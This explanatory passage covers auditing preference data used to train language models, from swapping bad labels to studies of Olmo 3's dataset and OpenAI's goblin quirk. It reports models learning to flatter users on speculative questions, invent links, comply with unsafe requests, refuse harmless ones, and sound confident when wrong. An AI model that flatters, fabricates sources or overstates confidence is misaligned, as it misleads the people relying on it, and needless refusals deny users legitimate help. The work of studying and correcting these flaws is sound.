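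The same swaps changed LMArena's ratings of language models. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points; a 50-point lead means an expected win rate of about 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Swapping a vote moves a rating about twice as far as deleting it would, because a loss becomes a win instead of disappearing.

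The researchers didn't need an accurate weight for refusals, because they used the estimate only to find the pairs. They would have swapped the same pairs if the true effect had been −20 points instead of −31. They also didn't need to know whether voters disliked the refusal itself, its tone or its lack of content, because they rejected the voters' choice whatever the reason for it. They would have needed an accurate weight if they had instead subtracted a fixed amount from the reward.

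The method requires judging which choices were bad, and some cases are debatable. In one published example, the user wants a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten her companions, and some developers would want their model to write it. Anyone who copies the method should read the pairs before swapping them and check afterwards that the reward model doesn't favour refusals of harmless requests.

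A quicker method is to use another model to flag labels as wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in several open datasets with scores from a separately trained reward model. The scores agreed with about 75% of the labels in UltraFeedback. Removing the pairs where the label and the scores disagreed improved two language models on almost all benchmarks. But if the reward model favours long answers, this filter will tend to remove pairs in which a short answer won, making the dataset more biased towards length.

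### What developers have found in their own data

Preference audits of this kind have begun to influence training. The Olmo 3 developers noticed that chosen responses were significantly longer than rejected ones, so they limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data for their non-reasoning model. They also reported that the 32B version's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 after preference training.

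In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) searched Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference dataset, for causes of such changes. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, both overall and for particular types of prompt. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and checked whether its answers changed as predicted.

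The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes for features that varied across the whole dataset, and 58% for features tied to particular groups of prompts. Many of these groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training may have had little effect on responses to them. The test used prompts from Dolci, and predictions could be worse for other prompts.

The audit found pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. Preference training made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, but also fewer harmless ones. In other pairs, the chosen response gave a flattering answer to a speculative physics question or included links on a sensitive topic. Nearly all the links that the trained model produced were made up.

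Finding these problems was easier than fixing them separately. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, most of their methods also reduced others, such as tables and emojis. They also targeted four behaviours tied to particular prompts. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had started to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. The "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour the outputs that contained those words. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting.

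The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, since these were not controlled edits. The reward could have favoured playfulness, with goblins as a side effect. This made little difference to OpenAI's decision to remove the reward and filter out training data with the creature words. However, GPT-5.5 had already started training and still had the habit.

### A hypothetical audit of confident tone

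Goblins and unsafe answers are easy cases because the developer already knows it doesn't want them. A confident tone is a harder case because people reasonably want a model to sound sure when it is right. Termignon and colleagues list confidence, length and emojis among the features of style that voters on compar:IA may favour even when the information is no better.

In a hypothetical example, a company finds that confident tone has a win-rate change of +25 points in its preference data, with length held fixed, so the more confident response wins 62.5% of the time. That is enough for predicting votes, but the company plans to train an assistant on the data and worries that the assistant will sound sure when it is wrong. It therefore needs to know what a model trained on the data will learn. Easier checks can first show whether there is a problem to fix.

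The company's researchers first read 100 pairs, including some in which the confident response lost. If the less confident response usually dodges the question, the feature mostly measures whether a response gives an answer, and they would rename it and leave the labels alone. The other possibility is that both responses usually answer, but one says "is" where the other says "may be".

The researchers next split the data by prompt. The effect is +30 points on questions with settled answers and +18 on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as next year's house prices. If it had vanished on the second group, raters would have been rewarding confidence only where it was justified, and the company could have kept the data as it was. The effect also remains when the researchers give each language model its own constant. If it had disappeared, the explanation might have been that the better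 models were also the more confident ones, and the company would have needed answers in both tones from each model.

A company auditing its feedback data may also want to know whether tired or hurried raters favour confident answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that datasets usually lack records of workload, breaks and what raters saw earlier. compar:IA collects no demographic information, so its builders can't tell whether a preference comes from a particular group of users. A company could start recording such details, but it can't recover them for old votes.

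Accuracy is the most obvious missing attribute, so experts check 1,000 pairs from the questions with known answers. The confident response wins in 62.5% of these pairs.

| Which response is accurate? | Pairs | How often the confident response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the confident one | 400 | 80% |
| Both or neither | 500 | 54% |
| Only the less confident one | 100 | 35% |

Much of the preference for confidence seems to come from accuracy. When the responses are equally accurate, the confident one wins only 54% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 58%. If that rate had stayed near 62%, accuracy would have explained little. For questions experts can't settle, a sensitivity analysis could still show how strongly accuracy would have to affect preferences to explain the result.

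In the 35 pairs in the last row of the table, raters chose a confident wrong answer over a less confident right one. The company can swap those labels without knowing the weight on confidence, and it can look for more such pairs in the rest of the data.

To test whether tone itself affects raters' choices, the researchers have a language model write a confident and a hedged version of each of 800 answers, half of them correct and half wrong. Raters then choose between the two versions. They prefer the confident version 58% of the time when the answer is correct and 56% when it is wrong, with an interval of about 51% to 61% for the wrong answers. Raters seem to reward confidence even in mistakes. If they had preferred the hedged version when the answer was wrong, the company would have had a good reason to keep the preference. Results close to 50% for both correct and wrong answers would have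 suggested that the apparent preference for confidence came from its bundling with accuracy, and the company would have collected more pairs that separate the two.

Finally, the company trains one copy of a small language model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, repeats both runs with several random seeds, and compares the models' stated confidence with their accuracy. If, for example, the original labels raise confidence by 12 points without improving accuracy, while the corrected labels raise confidence by 2, the company should use the corrected labels. If neither model becomes more overconfident, the company can keep the original labels, even though raters like a confident tone. If the model trained on the corrected labels starts to hedge on questions it answers correctly, the company needs to swap fewer labels or add pairs in which a confident correct answer wins.
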